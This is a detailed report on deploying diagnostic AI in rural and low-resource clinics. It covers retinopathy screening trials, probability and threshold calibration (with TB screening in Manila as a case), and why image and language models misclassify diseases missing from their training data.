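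The IDx-DR trial's published results are detailed enough to recalculate its accuracy with the excluded patients included. The software rejected the pictures of 33 people, 10 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. If those 10 never see an eye doctor, the system has in effect found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the clinic refers everyone with unreadable pictures, as it should, 183 of the 208 get a referral, or 88%, but specificity falls from a raw figure of 89.5% to 86%. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. In the worst case, with the software wrong about all of them, sensitivity among people with readable pictures would have been 80.7%.

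Referring everyone whose pictures the software can't read is difficult for a clinic that is hours from a hospital. Suppose a village service screens 1,000 people, 12% of them have the disease, and the software rejects 36.5% of the pictures. If the software matches IDx-DR's accuracy on the rest, the service would send about 365 people to the hospital for unreadable pictures and another 118 or so for positive results. Nearly half the patients would have to make a trip that screening was meant to help them avoid.

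In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that were using Google's system, and found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the project as one of the first published studies of its kind. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand failed the quality threshold, and it mentions poor lighting and weak connections. Patients' pupils stay small in a bright room, and a model's developers can do little about that.

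A remote human reader can interpret many of these pictures. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that when specialists in the American telemedicine service reviewed the pictures the software had flagged or rejected, the share of patients with a readable result rose to 95.6%. The combined system had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 98.2%. This arrangement seems sensible wherever a remote specialist has some time, since she reads only the difficult minority of cases. However, patients may have to wait for their results, and not all of them will do so.

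Some rejected pictures can also point to an eye problem. In the IDx-DR trial, 48% of the people whose data the researchers couldn't analyse had clouded lenses, compared with 10% of the others. A cataract thick enough to block the camera is also likely to block the patient's sight, and a surgeon can remove it.

### Getting people to the eye clinic

Autonomous systems may help most by screening people who would otherwise not be screened at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of ACCESS, a randomised trial at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. In the trial, 81 patients aged 8 to 21 were offered an IDx-DR exam on the spot, without dilating drops. The other 83 got a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. All of the first group completed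 an eye exam, compared with 22% of the second group within six months.

The 100% is partly a result of the design, because the patients were already in the building, though saving them a journey is also the argument for the method. Of the 25 young people whom the software flagged, 16 (64%) went to an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but that 22% is the same 18 people who had gone for their first exam, and none of them had the disease. Both groups therefore saw eye doctors about equally often, with 16 of 81 patients going in the software group and 18 of 82 in the other. The software helped by picking out better candidates for the visit.

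Measured against a retina specialist's reading of all the images, the software's specificity was 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 patients it flagged didn't have the disease. The trial included the specialist because the FDA hasn't cleared IDx-DR for people this young. One of the trial's authors is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the company that now sells the system.

RAIDERS, a randomised trial in Rwanda, is closer to the village clinic setting. Ansari and colleagues report that AI screening of 827 people with diabetes identified 275 who needed a referral. Some were told immediately, and the others later, after a person had graded their photographs. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those told later, which is about one extra attendance for every eight people told immediately. The evidence for this difference is modest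 (p = 0.048), and almost half of those told immediately still didn't go.

Since the software had flagged everyone in both groups, the gain in Rwanda came from speed. A human grader who answered within minutes might achieve the same, but few services can offer that. In Tanzania, patients normally wait two to four weeks for a phone call with their result, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the plan for a trial of 2,364 people. The trial's outcome is attendance among people who truly have disease that needs referral. This is a better outcome than either earlier trial used, because a system can't improve its result by referring healthy people.

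Across six studies, patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening as after usual care (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), according to *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*. Results varied too much between places for the average to be a reliable guide to any one clinic. The largest gains came where services had switched from referring everyone to referring only people with a positive result. Four of the six studies also included measures to encourage patients to attend, so adding the software alone may not increase uptake as much.

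### The patients nobody re-examines

According to Hanhart and colleagues, the software may clear 85% to 90% of the people screened, and no specialist sees them. A working service can therefore measure its positive predictive value from hospital records but not its sensitivity, because nobody counts the missed cases.

Services rarely look for missed cases, perhaps because finding each one takes so many re-examinations. The figures in AEYE-1 are consistent with 374 people cleared, four of whom had the disease, so a specialist would have to re-examine about 94 cleared patients to find one mistake. The same figures give a negative predictive value (the share of cleared people who are truly free of the disease) of 99%. That is mostly because the disease was uncommon, since a machine that cleared everybody would have been correct for about 88% of these patients.

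A scratched lens or a new camera could make the system much less sensitive. If sensitivity fell from 93% to 70%, with AEYE-1's 12.3% prevalence and unchanged specificity, missed cases per 1,000 people would rise from about 9 to 37. The negative predictive value would still be close to 96%. Referrals to the hospital would fall from about 190 to 160, and its staff might well welcome the lighter load.

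Annual screening gives a missed patient another chance, and the software rarely misses advanced disease. In a trial, IDx-DR detected all 16 participants with the most severe form. Both points are less reassuring where many patients don't return every year. Even when patients do return, the same software may miss the disease again for the same reason if it examines a similar photograph of the same eye.

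A specialist who re-read a sample of cleared photographs would catch some errors, but only those visible in the photographs. In the IDx-DR trial, scans of the retina's layers showed swelling at the centre of vision in 19 people. Expert readers using only good photographs recognised it in six of them. Photographs can also show signs of other eye diseases, such as glaucoma, that these systems are not designed to detect. A patient who hears that her result is normal may reasonably assume that her eyes are healthy, so the nurse has to tell her what the test looked for. If her sight has already blurred, she needs an eye examination whatever the software's result.

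## How is a diagnostic system calibrated for a new place?

A diagnostic system that works well in the hospital where its makers tested it may need adjusting for a village clinic. People call this adjustment calibration, but the word covers three different jobs:

- **Calibrating the instrument** means making sure that cameras, X-ray machines or sensors in different places record the same thing in the same way.
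- **Calibrating the probabilities** means making the model's stated risks match what happens. Of the patients whom it scores at 20%, about 20% should have the disease.
- **Choosing the threshold** means deciding which scores lead to a referral or a further test.

The equipment, the model's probabilities and the threshold for acting on them each need to be set separately. A model can give probabilities that are far too high even when the X-ray machine supplying its images is well adjusted. If the probabilities are accurate, the clinic still has to decide whether a 5% risk justifies a day's journey.

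Calibration starts with the instrument because its errors affect every later step. Two X-ray machines can show the same chest with different brightness and contrast, and software may mistake that difference for disease. In 2015, Dutch researchers standardised the appearance of 600 chest X-rays from different machines, which helped an early program find abnormalities, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Technique boosts x-ray CAD results for TB*.

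### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for every score *p*,

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

To check calibration, researchers group patients with known diagnoses by score and compare each group's average score with the share who are ill. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the model overstates the risk.

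In this invented example, a model gives only three scores. Its developers calibrated it at a city hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. A village service where 1% of patients have the disease now uses the model. Each place tests 10,000 people.

| Score | Hospital: ill / tested | Share ill | Village: ill / tested | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 / 500 | 90% | 45 / 100 | 45% |
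| 50% | 360 / 720 | 50% | 36 / 432 | 8.3% |
| 2% | 190 / 8,780 | 2% | 19 / 9,468 | 0.2% |

The model's scores are accurate in the hospital and badly wrong in the village, but it ranks patients equally well in both. In each place, a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person 89% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is the area under the curve (AUC), which many diagnostic studies report. It depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that half of the patients given a 50% risk are ill.

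Two other measures do respond to wrong probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed risk across the score groups, weighted by the number of patients in each:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share ill}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\right|$$

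Lower is better for both. In the village, the model's Brier score is 0.0175. Telling every villager that her risk is 1% would score 0.0099, so the model's probabilities are worse than using no model, even though its ranking is useful. In the hospital, where the model is well calibrated, its Brier score is higher, at 0.041, because outcomes are harder to predict when more people are ill. So Brier scores aren't directly comparable between places with different prevalence.

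The ECE in the village is only about 0.04 because almost everyone is in the lowest group, where the error is two percentage points. This low average hides an error of more than 40 points among the people the clinic might refer, so a buyer should ask for the reliability diagram as well as the ECE.

### Correcting for a rarer disease

If only the prevalence has changed, the clinic can correct the scores without collecting new images. The correction works on odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. By Bayes' theorem, a patient's odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the test's evidence. The old prevalence is built into the score, so the clinic divides it out and puts the new one in:

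$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Here π is the prevalence. Going from 10% to 1% multiplies the odds by (1/99) ÷ (1/9), or 1/11. A score of 50% has odds of 1, which become 1/11, or a probability of about 8%. A score of 90% becomes 45%. These probabilities match the village column, and the Brier score falls to 0.0077. The AUC stays at 89% because the ranking is unchanged.

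The correction can change who travels. Suppose the service considers a referral worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more, as in the earlier net benefit example. With the original scores, it would refer the 432 villagers in the middle group, 396 of whom are healthy. With the corrected scores, it would not refer them, and would miss the 36 who are ill. The correction lets the service apply the limit it chose, though 10% may not be the right limit.

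The old prevalence in the formula is the prevalence in the data the developers used to calibrate the model. It may be unlike any real clinic's, because developers often add extra cases of disease. The clinic also needs a decent estimate of its own prevalence. If the true figure is 2% rather than 1%, a score of 50% should become 16%, twice the corrected value above.

The correction also assumes that ill people produce the same spread of scores in both places, and that healthy people do too. This assumption often fails for tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs. The World Health Organization's 2021 toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* gives several reasons. People found through community screening tend to have milder disease than people who come to a clinic coughing. In people with HIV, tuberculosis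 less often leaves the cavities that show up clearly on an X-ray. Smoking can change how healthy lungs look, and old tuberculosis leaves scars that software may mistake for new disease. Changing the prevalence term cannot correct for these differences.

### Learning from local cases

The clinic then needs local patients with known diagnoses. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a simple curve from the old scores to the local outcomes:

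$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The number *a* moves every score up or down. If *b* is 1, the formula works like the prevalence correction, except that the clinic estimates the size of the shift from its own patients. A *b* below 1 reduces the gap between high and low scores, which helps when a model's high scores are too high and its low scores are too low.

The number of cases needed depends mainly on how many of them are ill. In a place with 1% prevalence, 1,000 patients with known diagnoses include about ten with the disease, which is too few to learn much from. With 100 ill patients, the service can estimate its prevalence to within about a fifth, which is enough for a rough value of *a*. Checking the whole range of scores takes many more patients. If 20 of 100 patients with scores near 20% are ill, the true share could still be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. As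 in an audit, the patients must include some the software cleared.

### When the mix of diseases changes

Adjusting for local prevalence doesn't change how a model for one disease ranks patients by risk, but it can change which diagnosis a model for many diseases ranks first for a patient. Suppose a model gives a rash a 50% chance of being eczema, 30% of being a fungal infection and 20% of being something else. If fungal infections, relative to the other conditions, are three times as common locally as in the model's training data, the chances become about 31% for eczema, 56% for a fungal infection and 13% for something else, so a fungal infection becomes the most likely diagnosis.

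*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem using a skin model from Google, which funded the work and employs many of the researchers. The model takes up to six photographs and answers to 25 questions about the patient, and gives a probability for each of 419 conditions. Its developers trained it on 41,290 cases. The researchers tested it on cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco that were not in its training data, with photographs taken by clinicians in some cases and by patients in others. They counted an answer as correct if the model's three most likely conditions included the top diagnosis of a panel of dermatologists.

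The model was correct for 73.6% of the 1,681 patients with clinicians' photographs and 70.7% of the 569 with their own, compared with 82.6% of held-out cases from sources like those in its training data. The clinics' own dermatologists were correct for 78.7% and 87.3% of the two patient groups, respectively. The mix of conditions may explain the model's lower accuracy in the clinics, where skin infections were more common than in the training data and inflammatory conditions such as acne and psoriasis were less common. Patients' amateur photography didn't seem to be the cause, since the difference between the model's results for the two groups could easily be chance.

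To test this, Rikhye and colleagues drew 500 cases of each kind so that the mix of conditions matched the development data. Accuracy rose to 83.6% for clinicians' photographs and 79.1% for patients'. This helped explain the errors but did not prevent any, because the model was unchanged. The reverse experiment suggests that the mix had a smaller effect. When the researchers resampled the development cases to match the clinics' mix, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 78.9%, still well above the model's accuracy on the clinics' own cases. Something else about those patients or their records probably also made the cases harder to diagnose.

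The researchers then tried to improve the model by adjusting it with about a fifth of the local cases, and they tested it on the rest.

| Change to the model | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Scores recalibrated | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained on the old images, reweighted to the local mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrained with a random fifth of the local cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
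| Retrained with local cases chosen to favour unfamiliar conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Only the final layer retrained, with such cases, then recalibrated | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| *Dermatologists, for comparison* | *77.8%* | *86.8%* |

Recalibration alone recovered about four points for clinicians' photographs and eight for patients'. Rikhye and colleagues say it needs only the expected mix of conditions, but they fitted it on labelled local cases, so a clinic that knows only the mix might gain less. Training on a random fifth of the local cases added little for clinicians' photographs, while training on a selection that favoured unfamiliar conditions added about 11 points. Retraining only the model's last layer, which turns its internal description of a case into diagnoses, worked as well as retraining the whole model. This helps health services with little computing power, though they still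 need dermatologists to label the cases.

These results come from one model in one part of California, and the adjustment and test cases came from the same clinics. The study found no link between skin tone and the model's errors, but it recorded only 63 patients with the two darkest skin types and had no skin type for more than 500, so the finding is weak reassurance for a clinic in Malawi. The main outcome was accuracy, so a clinic can't tell from the improvements whether diagnoses the model gives a 70% probability are now right seven times in ten. None of these adjustments can be relied on for a condition absent from both the training data and the added local cases, which the next section covers.

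### Confidence stated in words

Language models, the software behind diagnostic chatbots, can attach a number such as "90% sure" to a diagnosis. The model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the number may not match how often such diagnoses are right. A clinic should treat it as an uncalibrated score until someone has compared it with outcomes.

A chatbot's stated confidence can be checked against its accuracy in the same way as any other model's. Suppose a chatbot attaches 90% to 200 diagnoses and 130 of them prove correct. Recalibration would replace 90% with 65%. If the chatbot attaches 90% to nearly every diagnosis, however, the corrected figure is accurate but almost useless, because the nurse can't use it to tell which patients need a doctor. The test also has to use the same instructions and language as the clinic, since a change in wording can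 change the number. Another approach is to give the model the same case several times and use the level of agreement between its answers as the score. That score needs checking too, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Where to draw the line for tuberculosis

In tuberculosis screening, for example, computer-aided detection (CAD) software gives each chest X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 100. People who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which determines whether they have the disease. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, points out that a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of having the disease and isn't equivalent to a 30 from another product.

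WHO (2021) recommended that CAD "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, both in screening and in triage (sorting patients who have come for care). The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its experts compared three products with human readers after setting each product to find 90% of cases. Accuracy varied widely from place to place for both software and people, and the two ranges overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference between them. They also noted that the software could not detect lung diseases other than tuberculosis.

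WHO (2025) kept the recommendation. In June 2025, WHO announced that six products had met its standards after an independent evaluation. In the announcement, reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO repeated that children under 15 are not covered and that anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

WHO advises each programme to set its own threshold, even for an approved product, and then keep monitoring the results. Its 2021 toolkit calls setting the threshold "calibration", although this doesn't change the scores themselves. The programme first chooses the people it intends to screen, such as miners or the residents of a rural district. In the more rigorous version of the calibration study, everyone eligible gets an X-ray, a score and a sputum test, including people whose X-rays look normal.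 An online tool then calculates, for every possible threshold, how many cases the programme would find, how many it would miss and what the tests would cost.

To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, the programme needs 138 people with tuberculosis. If 2% of the population has the disease, the programme must test 6,900 people to find them, which would cost about $90,000 at the $13 per test that WHO assumes. At a prevalence of 0.5%, it must test 27,600 people. It is cheaper to use 138 known patients and 138 people without the disease, but known patients from a clinic's files are often sicker than those a screening team would find, which can make the software look better than it is. Existing national surveys may help programmes avoid this expense. Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs (2024), in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation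 in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, conclude that programmes screening whole populations can use these surveys to set thresholds.

WHO illustrates the choice with a fictional prison programme whose figures imply about 3,000 cases among 100,000 people. At a threshold of 10, the programme would miss 14 cases but would test about 92% of the people it X-rayed, at a cost of $1.8 million. At a threshold of 99, it would spend about $63,000 and miss 93% of the cases. The tool can show what each threshold would cost, but the programme has to decide how many missed patients it will accept.

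### Thirty tests a day

In Manila, the first calibration decision depended largely on laboratory capacity. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile X-ray service that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district. The service screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could run 30 confirmatory tests for people flagged by the software. The service could therefore refer at most 30 of 87 people, or about 35%, without creating a backlog. Many residents moved often for work, so a late result might never reach the patient.

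The team ran the software on 641 X-rays that the service had taken before it had CAD. Radiologists had referred 224 of those people, also 35%, and the 224th-highest score was 27. The team set the first threshold slightly lower, at 25, to avoid missing cases. In the first two weeks the software flagged 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. They had very little data, and the difference could have been due to chance, but the higher threshold kept referrals safely within the limit, at about 33%. After eight months the team had enough results to compare thresholds properly.

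| Threshold | Samples collected | Cases found | Cases missed, compared with 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 60 (maker's recommendation) | 639 | 252 | 88 |

The useful figure for setting the threshold is the number of extra tests needed to find one more case. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 requires about ten extra tests per additional case, which is few by most standards. Lowering it from 32 to 28 requires 57. The team raised the threshold to 32 and rejected the manufacturer's setting of 60, which would have missed 26% of cases.

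A service can find more patients with a higher threshold if that lets it screen more people. Thirty tests a day are enough to screen about 92 people at a threshold of 28 and about 121 at 32. Based on the share of people found to have tuberculosis in each period, the service would find about 4.5 cases a day at the lower threshold and 5.1 at the higher one, provided that the truck can X-ray the extra people and that they come.

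The Manila figures don't show how many cases the service missed among people who scored below 28, because most of them never had a sputum test. WHO's full method would have filled this gap. Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% to 97%, but this covers only cases among people above the threshold. Anyone with warning symptoms, such as a cough lasting two weeks, gave a sample whatever their score, which would have caught some of the cases below the threshold. But in a 2016 national survey, 26% of Filipinos with tuberculosis had no symptoms.

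A programme can raise its testing capacity instead of its threshold. The Manila team bought two more testing machines and hired technicians to run them. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* announces new recommendations that could help, including tests that staff can run close to the patient and sputum pooling. In pooling, a laboratory tests several people's sputum together and retests each person's sample only if the pool is positive. If 15% of samples are positive, as in Manila at the threshold of 28, pools of four would let 30 tests cover about 41 people, assuming that mixing the samples hid no cases. The gain would be larger where fewer samples are positive.

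A software update can undo this calibration. Preliminary figures from the Stop TB Partnership compare two versions of CAD4TB, the product used in Manila. At a threshold of 50, version 6 found 97% of cases and spared 30% of people the confirmatory test, while version 7 found 90% and spared 52%. Version 7 was the better product overall, but a programme that installed it and kept the old threshold would have missed 10% of cases instead of 3%. A programme would detect a change that large if it kept a few hundred local X-rays with known results and ran them through each new version before anyone relied on it.

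## Why does AI misclassify conditions it has never seen?

Recalibration can correct a model's probabilities for the diseases it covers, but it can't add new diseases. Many diagnostic models use closed-set classification, which sorts every case into one of the categories in the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) contrasts this with open-set recognition, in which a model must also reject cases that belong to none of its categories. A closed-set model can't reject a case, so if a patient's disease isn't among its categories, it assigns the case to a different disease, often with a high probability.

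### How a wrong answer reaches 94%

In this invented example, a skin model covers eczema, psoriasis and ringworm (a fungal infection). A villager has a rash from a different infection, which the list doesn't include. The model first gives each listed disease a raw score *z*, and a formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

| | Raw score *z* | *e* to the power *z* | Probability |
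|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Psoriasis | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Ringworm | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

An AI classifier that lists only three skin diseases, with probabilities that must add up to 100%, divides the full 100% among them, leaving none for "something else". If a patient has an infection that isn't on the list, the nurse may still see "eczema, 94%" and hand over a steroid cream, which can make some infections worse.

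Only the differences between the scores matter. If every score were ten points lower, at −6, −9 and −10, the result would still be 94% eczema. The figure means that the rash looks much more like eczema than like psoriasis or ringworm, which can be true of a rash that doesn't look much like any of them. During training, the model learned which features separate the three diseases, so an infection with the features typical of eczema will get a high eczema score.

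A calibration test can miss this problem if everyone in it has one of the three listed diseases. The model may be right in 94% of the cases where it reports 94% confidence, but the nurse can't use that result to judge its reliability for patients with a fourth disease.

Developers can add an "other" category, but they have to train it on examples of specific conditions. A model that learned "other" from photographs of warts and cysts may still mistake an unfamiliar infection for eczema.

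### Separate yes-or-no answers

Some models calculate a separate probability for each disease, so the probabilities needn't add up to 100%. They usually convert each disease's score, *z*, to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). An unlisted rash that scores 4 for eczema still gets a 98% probability of eczema. If it scores −3 for all three diseases, each gets a probability of about 5%, and the model returns no finding, as it would for healthy skin.

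*CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of model on chest X-rays. The study trained it to recognise three common conditions and "no disease", and treated six other conditions, including fractures and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), as unseen. One version trained without any X-rays that showed the six conditions. A second version trained on those X-rays too, without labels for the six conditions, but could still learn that the images were not normal. When the only disease present was an unseen one, the first version was worse at separating diseased from disease-free X-rays, with an AUC 0.028 lower than the second's (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.047).

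Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to classify unseen diseases as "no disease", and warn that the resulting delays could be life-threatening. The measured loss in AUC is small, probably because many lung conditions look somewhat alike. But AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show how many patients with a collapsed lung a clinic would send home. The models still detected the three familiar conditions when an unseen one was also present, so a patient who has only an unseen disease is at greater risk than one who also has a familiar disease.

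### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

A case can be unfamiliar to a model for quite different reasons, and better training data would help with only some of them.

- **The disease is new to medicine.** Nobody has labelled images of it, so no developer could have included it.
- **Doctors know the disease, but the training data lacked it.** Developers could fix this by collecting cases, though rare diseases make that slow and expensive.
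- **A listed disease looks unusual.** The right answer is available, but the model picks another one.
- **The disease lies outside the test's purpose.** The model answers its own question correctly, and the patient is still ill.

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed patients with pneumonia that tests for the usual causes didn't explain, and laboratory work then revealed the new coronavirus that causes COVID-19. CheXpert, the set of 224,316 chest X-rays that Shi and colleagues used, had come out earlier that year. A model trained on its 14 labels could at best have reported "pneumonia" or "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid) in a patient with COVID-19. That would have been correct and might have led to treatment, but it would not have alerted anyone to the need to isolate her. The Wuhan doctors were also comparing several patients and had laboratory results, whereas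 an X-ray model assesses one image at a time.

Mpox, a viral infection that causes a blistering rash, shows how a known disease can be missing from an AI's list of diagnoses. Doctors first identified it in a person in 1970, and it spread worldwide in 2022, but it fits none of the eight diagnoses in the skin-image competition described below.

An unusual appearance can make a disease harder for AI to identify. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is usually dark. In that competition, the 25 best algorithms correctly identified 71% of pigmented melanomas on average, but only 46% of those without pigment. They misclassified 27% of the unpigmented melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, a less dangerous cancer.

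*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) deals with recordings of the brain's electrical activity, where the unknown cases are often ambiguous seizures or rare seizure types. Researchers usually test models by hiding whole categories of ordinary images, and these categories may be easier to recognise as different.

A test designed to detect only diabetic retinopathy can give correct results and still leave other eye diseases undetected. Suppose that 1,000 people with diabetes take a perfect test (the figures are invented). Of these, 100 have retinopathy and 50 have glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, and having one disease doesn't affect the chance of having the other. The test flags all 100 people with retinopathy and clears the other 900, about 45 of whom have glaucoma. One in 20 of the people told "no diabetic retinopathy"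 therefore has a disease that could blind them, and a more sensitive retinopathy test can't reduce that number.

The software will flag some patients with a blocked vein in the retina by chance, because the bleeding can look like retinopathy. An eye doctor can then correct the diagnosis. But nobody designed the software to find blocked veins or tested whether it does, so a clinic can't rely on it to catch them.

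### The 2019 skin-image challenge

In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a public competition that measured how algorithms handle diseases absent from their training data. Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022). Contestants received 25,331 training images from clinics in Vienna and Barcelona, each labelled with one of eight diagnoses. The images were taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that cuts out surface glare. The test set of 8,238 images also included other conditions, which the algorithms were supposed to assign to a ninth category, "not trained". That category held 2,047 images, a quarter of the test set, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

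The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of an algorithm's success rates in each category. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on the Vienna images, which came from an earlier benchmark, but only 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers chose to be closer to everyday practice.

Unlisted diseases explain only part of the fall in accuracy. Across all the entries, median balanced accuracy was 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on the Barcelona images without the unlisted diseases, and 42% with them. Most of the fall therefore came from harder photographs of diseases the algorithms had trained on. Balanced accuracy also understates the problem, since an algorithm that fails completely in one of nine categories loses at most a ninth of the total score.

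The 25 best algorithms did much worse on the unlisted images alone. On average, they put 11% of these images in the right category, about what random guessing among nine categories would achieve. They labelled 47% as cancer, although most of the unlisted conditions were harmless. The errors varied with the condition.

| Unlisted condition | Labelled cancer | Labelled precancerous | Labelled a harmless growth | Labelled "not trained" (correct) |
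|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 57% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Normal variations, such as darker patches | 53% | 7% | 28% | 12% |
| Inflammation, such as eczema | 48% | 19% | 23% | 10% |
| Other benign tumours | 39% | 13% | 36% | 11% |
| Infections | 30% | 7% | 49% | 14% |

The most common mistake was labelling scars and inflamed skin as basal cell carcinoma, and Combalia and colleagues suggest this happened because all of them are pink. They warn that clinics which acted on these results would carry out many unnecessary biopsies. For a patient in a village, a false cancer alarm means a long journey, but at least a specialist will see them. The mistakes with infections may be more worrying, because the algorithms labelled about half of them as moles or other harmless growths, and a patient with that result might get no treatment.

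The contestants knew about the ninth category and tried to prepare for it. The best-performing team collected extra photographs of healthy skin, warts and cysts to represent it. Other teams let their models assign an image to none of the eight known categories, or measured how evenly the model spread its probabilities. The top algorithm still recognised only 1.6% of the images in the ninth category. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis* cites research in which models that were better at the known categories also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones, but the winning algorithm did not follow this pattern.

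### Newer image models

These algorithms are seven years old, but newer image models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-category skin model on dermatoscope images and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, an average across categories that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74.3% to 54.9%. In a separate test with diagnoses outside the four categories, its outputs had limited ability to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar cases. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a method designed to distinguish them. When set to accept 95% of familiar cases, even its best version also accepted about 74% of images of unseen skin diseases.

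Much of the newer research doesn't test unlisted diseases. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports a balanced accuracy of 65.0% on the ISIC test set, against 63.6% for the 2019 winner, but advises caution about the comparison because it left out the images of unlisted diseases. If the winner's 63.6% averages all nine categories, including 1.6% for the unlisted one, its average for the eight listed diseases was about 71%, which is higher than the newer system's 65.0%.

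More training data will reduce the number of diseases a model has never seen. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* that PanDerm, a large skin model, learned from more than two million images from 11 institutions. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, it significantly outperformed other models on nine of ten public datasets. But in those tests it had to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses or say whether a lesion was melanoma, so the results don't show what it does with a disease outside the list.

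### Do language models escape the list?

A language model writes its diagnosis as text, so it can name any disease described in its training data, answer "I'm not sure" or suggest a test. *SkinFlow* (2026) tests skin diagnosis without a fixed list, using about 1,200 images of some 200 conditions, and gives credit for closely related diagnoses. For a clinic that sees many kinds of disease, this is a more realistic test than a choice among eight conditions.

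A model may fail to diagnose a rare disease even if it can name the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a 2026 preprint by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, pooled 15 studies with 39,529 cases. The models ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%). They did so in 52.0% of cases on RareBench, a set of test cases in which 29% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and in 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, where 53% of the diseases are that rare.

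Rarity probably explains only some of that gap. A third set of cases has about the same share of very rare diseases as RareBench, yet models got only 16–20% of its cases right, compared with 32–46% on RareBench. The third set contains one case of each disease, while RareBench often has several. Nguyen and colleagues also rated every result as being at high risk of bias, usually because the model's training data might have included the test cases. If it did, the published figures overstate accuracy for a patient whose case nobody has written up.

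One of the pooled studies tested a language model called MINT, which its developers had given extra training on a set of rare diseases. On new patients, MINT ranked the right disease first in 47.6% of cases if the disease was in that set and 7.0% if it wasn't. The untrained diseases may have been harder, since even a model that looked up medical information before answering scored only 13.8% on them, about twice MINT's score. Looking things up seems sensible for a clinic, because an editor can add a new disease to a reference source faster than a developer can retrain a model.

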